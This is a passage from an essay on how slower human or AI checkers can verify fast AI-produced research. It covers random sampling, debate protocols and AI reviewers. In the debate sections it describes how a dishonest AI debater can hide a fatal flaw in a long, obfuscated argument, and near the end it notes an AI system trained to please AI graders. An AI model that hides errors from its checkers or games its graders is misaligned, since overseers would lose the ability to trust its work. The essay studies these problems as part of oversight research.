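Anthropic had reasons to want either result, since rapid progress appeals to investors and crossing a safety threshold invites scrutiny. There is no sign that it manipulated the evidence, and it let METR publish conclusions that the company's August report had avoided. Still, METR could have caught some kinds of manipulation more easily by running the unreleased models itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, argued that repeatable tests matter alongside access. A second evaluator with the same records could repeat METR's analysis and make its own choices about dates, models and difficulty. If it also arrived at about 2, the public could rely less on METR's judgement, even with the redactions.

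## What can a slower checker still establish about a faster system?

When an AI system produces claims faster than people can read them, checkers have to leave most of the work unread. They can still read a random sample to estimate how much of the rest is wrong, and they can ask other AI systems to point out the steps most likely to contain an error. Both methods depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

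### How a backlog grows

Suppose ten specialists each spend ten hours a week checking papers, and a careful check takes 20 hours. They finish five papers a week. If eight arrive each week, the backlog grows by three a week. After a year, 156 papers are waiting, and one that arrives then must wait about 31 weeks. After two years the wait is about 62 weeks, and it keeps growing as long as papers arrive faster than the specialists finish them.

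If AI tools cut each check to 12 hours after the first year, the specialists would finish about 8.3 papers a week, and the backlog would shrink by only one paper every three weeks. Clearing the 156 papers would take nine years at that rate. If nine papers a week arrived instead of eight, the backlog would start growing again.

It makes sense for the specialists to start with the results that other work depends on, because an error there does the most harm. The remaining papers would then go unchecked, and reading a random sample of them is the way to learn something about them that takes the least work.

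### What 60 random papers can show

Suppose a fraction p of the papers in a large release contain a serious error. A paper drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − p, so 60 papers drawn at random are all sound with probability (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If reviewers find all 60 sampled papers sound, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%, because at any higher rate a sample with no faulty papers would turn up less than one time in 20. If they find one faulty paper, the limit rises to about 8%.

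The ten specialists could check 60 papers in 12 weeks, but checking all 722 in OpenAI's October release would take them almost three years. If 5% of the 722 were flawed, that would be 36 papers, and the sample would not show which ones. Within four days of the release, people had found 17 papers that had to be withdrawn or repaired. A random sample of 60 would have had about a three in four chance of including at least one of them.

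The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every faulty paper they read. If they recognise only half, the true error rate could be twice as high. The BMJ's reviewers noticed about 29% of the major errors planted in medical papers. This rate is per error, not per paper, but it gives a rough idea of how much the limit could rise.

| Papers read, all judged sound | Limit if reviewers recognise every faulty paper | If they recognise half | If they recognise 29% |
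|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 9.7% | 16.8% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.4% |

The sample must also be random. A laboratory that picks the 60 papers itself can pick its best ones, and a clean result then gives no information about the rest. To prevent this, the laboratory should publish the whole release, or hashes of it, before anyone draws the sample. Freivalds' test for matrix products likewise requires the claimed product to be fixed before the checker draws a random vector.

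Even a perfect random sample is a poor check on any one result. A sample of 60 from 722 papers has only an 8% chance of including a particular paper. If that paper claims to settle a famous problem, a low error rate in the others is weak evidence that the claim is correct. Errors can also spread from one paper to another, as when a sign error forced OpenAI to withdraw three papers at once. Checkers should therefore read the most important results in full, along with the papers they rely on, and sample from the rest.

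Sampling also doesn't work well inside a single proof. If one step in a 1,000-step proof is false, a reader who checks 60 random steps will miss it 94% of the time, so the reader needs someone to point it out.

### Debate between two AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using a rival AI system to help check another's claims. The two systems receive the same question, give their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information, and each system tries to win. The paper presents debate as a way to train AI systems, but a checker could use the same procedure on a finished claim. Its central assumption is that in these debates "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

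One of their examples is a dispute about how many prime numbers there are below some limit. Take a limit of 16. The correct count is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but a dishonest debater, Alice, claims seven. Her opponent, Bob, makes her split the count in half again and again:

1. Alice says there are four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. The first number is right, so Bob disputes the second.
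2. She splits the three into one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the two.
3. She splits the two into one from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob disputes the second.
4. She now has to say which of 14 and 15 is prime, and picks 15.

The judge divides 15 by 3, and Alice loses. If the limit were 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would take 100 rounds instead of four, and the judge would still test only one number. The best method Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes directly would take about 10¹⁵ steps.

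"AI Safety via Debate" compares debates between AI systems to the complexity classes P, NP and PSPACE. A judge working alone with little time can answer only questions in P. If one AI system supplies a certificate, the judge can confirm answers to questions in NP. If a second system can attack the certificate and the two then take turns replying, the judge can decide any question in PSPACE, provided both systems play perfectly.

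An interactive proof with a single prover reaches the same class, but Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that such proofs need mathematically exact tasks. The theorem IP = PSPACE fails once some steps depend on a judgement that nobody can write down as a formula, such as whether a study has a clear flaw. Competition between two provers can make up for some of this loss.

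Debates about less exact matters can narrow in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical debate between two AI systems about a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The system that wrote the change traces the function step by step, and the critic objects to a single step that uses an outside library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library the company runs. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

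For their first experiment, Irving and colleagues used a weak image classifier as the judge. It had to identify handwritten digits from only six pixels and was right 59.4% of the time. When two debaters chose which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

In Irving and colleagues' image experiment, the debaters could not lie about the pixels they showed the judge. The researchers write that a debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if the judge never sees the coin. For the same reason, a judge cannot learn from a debate how many failed attempts came before a proof if only the laboratory has the records.

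### Errors that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting example, Bob has to know the correct count for every range. But a real AI system may detect that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* (2020), after testing debates with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

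Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two large unknown primes. An honest debater uses a standard test to show that it has smaller factors, without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and therefore none at all. At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. Anyone who could always tell could find a factor by asking about a thousand times with different values of X.

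The dishonest debater can then make the same complaint about the honest proof, that it must contain an error nobody can find. Both arguments are long. Every step the judge checks in the honest one is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. If one step in 10,000 is false, checking 100 at random has only a 1% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool anyone, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for factors. The physics debates worried them more, because honest and dishonest arguments looked alike. To build a dishonest argument, a debater repeatedly picks a statement that sounds relevant and would be true about half the time if the debater's answer were wrong. After many such choices, the argument rests on several false statements, and the debater doesn't need to know which ones.

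Long arguments can be hard to trust even when they are honest. In some of these debates, the judge had to be at least 99% confident about individual steps to favour the honest side. If each of 60 steps has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all are right is only about 55%. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument when it is either small enough for a random search to find any flaw or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws.

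### Two ways to deal with hidden errors

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded in 2023 with a method they call doubly-efficient debate. One system writes out its whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The other reads all of it and objects to one step, and people judge only that step. The amount of human work stays the same no matter how long the argument is. An honest debater needs little more computing power than working through the argument takes, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

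This requires three things. First, there must be an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. Second, the AI systems must accurately predict how people would judge any step. Third, small differences of opinion must not add up to a different conclusion. A number K measures how much these differences can add up. If two groups of people never differ by more than one percentage point on any step, their probabilities of reaching the conclusion can differ by at most K points.

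One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One system leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of people would say the study has a clear flaw. The other system objects. If the share of raters who see a flaw is close enough to 75%, the first system wins.

The number of ratings does not depend on the length of the review, but it can still be very large. When K is 1, the published protocol calls for about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because it must measure the raters' opinion to within a fifth of a percentage point. Those constants come from a proof rather than a practical design, so the result is better read as showing what is possible than as a usable procedure.

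A proof assistant already does the same job for mathematics without human raters, so the 2023 method is most useful for arguments that depend on judgement and cannot be written in Lean.

The second method, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, does not require the full argument. One system, the prover Alice, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator Bob, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice must then choose one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If she can't find a mistake in Bob's probabilities, he wins.

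This takes away the advantage of hiding an error, because Bob no longer has to find it himself. In the RSA-2048 example, Bob could give each of Alice's statements a probability of about 50%. To win, Alice would have to say which of them deserved a higher probability, and she can't do that without knowing roughly where the factors are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob with computing power comparable to Alice's can win on average against a dishonest Alice.

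An honest Alice has a harder task than before, because Bob can defeat her by giving slightly low probabilities to many true statements. She can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in those probabilities hardly affect the conclusion. A program supported by many overlapping tests may meet this condition, since no single test is essential. A long proof in which every step must be right probably does not. If Alice has no stable argument for a true claim, the judge will reject it. Rejecting such claims is reasonable for safety, but it means a slower checker could not confirm some real advances.

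The main theorem also covers only questions where the correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that people could check with enough time. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) takes another approach. It returns to a single prover, with no rival, and studies which tasks involving outside judgements a checker can verify.

### Do debates help human judges?

These theorems assume that a human judge gives correct, or at least consistent, answers. Only experiments can show whether people are reliable enough.

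In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Some read a debate between two AI systems, and others heard from a single AI adviser that argued for one side. Among people whose earlier beliefs matched the scientific consensus, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with a single adviser.

The second result matters more for checking AI claims, because a laboratory that publishes a system's own explanation of its work gives readers something like the single adviser. In this experiment, that adviser made people worse judges than they had been without help. Judges did better with a debate, but they still got nearly three in ten claims wrong, and the debate helped people less if they started out sceptical of the consensus.

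*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reaches a less encouraging conclusion. The researchers fixed the evidence and conclusion of each debater's turn in advance and varied how the debater connected the two, which separates the effect of the facts from the effect of their presentation. If presentation alone can sway judges, an honest debater with better evidence can still lose.

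Other researchers have used weaker AI models instead of people as judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report some positive signs in the results on standard question sets. These judges are cheap enough to use thousands of times, but they have the weaknesses of AI reviewers.

### AI systems as reviewers

Experts could examine each gap that AI critics alleged in Masullo's 940-page draft, but a verdict on a whole piece of work is much harder to check.

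In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can reach such verdicts. They asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals, all written by an AI model. From the scores they chose 92 pairs in which one researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better. They then asked AI models to pick the better proposal in each pair. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time. Baig et al. estimated that other researchers would agree 77% of the time.

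With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

The human figure also needs caution. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only confident judgements made after discussion in pairs, and rose further when they required a large difference in scores. The models had no such discussion. The test also measures agreement with experts, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which lead to good research.

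Some of the models' mistakes had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. An outside checker can reduce this effect by running each comparison in both orders, as Baig and colleagues did. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

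Judgements of novelty are similarly unstable. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes to the test setup can produce very different verdicts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns against relying solely on the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that reviews papers.

AI models do much better when they can test their ideas. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments, a separate AI agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

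These two results are compatible, because in Sherburn's test every experiment returned evidence that could correct a bad idea, while in TASTE the model had to judge a proposal before anyone had tried it. A checker can therefore trust an AI reviewer that runs the code or repeats the analysis more than one that only reads the paper.

Developers may also train AI systems, on purpose or by accident, to score well with AI reviewers. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but if he is right, a high rating from an AI reviewer is weaker evidence of quality when the work is Astra's than when it is a person's.

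### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Adding more AI reviewers helps only if they miss different errors. Suppose two models each miss 30% of faulty papers. If their mistakes are independent, only 9% of faulty papers will get past both, but if they always miss the same papers, the figure stays at 30%. With five models, the figures are about 0.2% and 30%.

Real models fall somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of many language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about a third if they had picked at random among three wrong options. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. The exact figure may not apply to newer models, or to reviewing a proof,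 which is a different task from choosing an answer.

Checkers could plant errors to measure how often two models miss the same ones. Suppose each model misses 30 of 100 planted errors, with 24 of them missed by both. The second model then catches only six of the 30 errors the first missed, instead of the 21 expected if their misses were independent.

Planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones, so people should also read a random sample of the papers that every AI reviewer approved. A few readers can then use the same calculation as for the 60 papers to set an upper limit on how often the AI reviewers are all wrong together, though the readers' own mistakes could make that limit inaccurate.

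Shared errors also weaken debate. If both debaters are copies of one model, they can miss the same mistake, and then neither will point it out to the judge. The same problem applies when a model reviews its own work, as a fresh copy of OpenAI's model did in the study of ordinary conjectures, where it approved 84% of the answers.

### What later use can reveal

A result that passes its first review can still fail when someone tries to build on it. For example, the first version of the paper on prover-estimator debate, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem. It defined a stable argument using the probability of each smaller claim given the others, when it should have used the probability of each claim by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues added them as co-authors on the corrected version of July 2026. For up to about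 13 months, anyone who used the theorem was relying on a faulty version.

By contrast, the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate included a Lean version of a main theorem from the start. The Lean version uses slightly different constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advised readers who were unsure to trust the Lean constants.

Later use of a result can expose errors, depending on how people use it. Mathematicians who extend a proof have to understand its steps and may notice a gap. Those who only cite the theorem will notice a problem only if it leads to something they know is false, so a flawed proof of a true theorem could go unnoticed indefinitely.

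Suppose each person who uses a faulty result has a 5% chance of discovering the fault. After 20 users, there is still a 36% chance that nobody has noticed. It takes about 60 users to bring this below 5%, by the same formula as for the 60 papers, and by then 60 pieces of work may depend on the fault. Undoing that dependence can be slow. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms that organisations had already built into the internet, and replacing those algorithms will take years.
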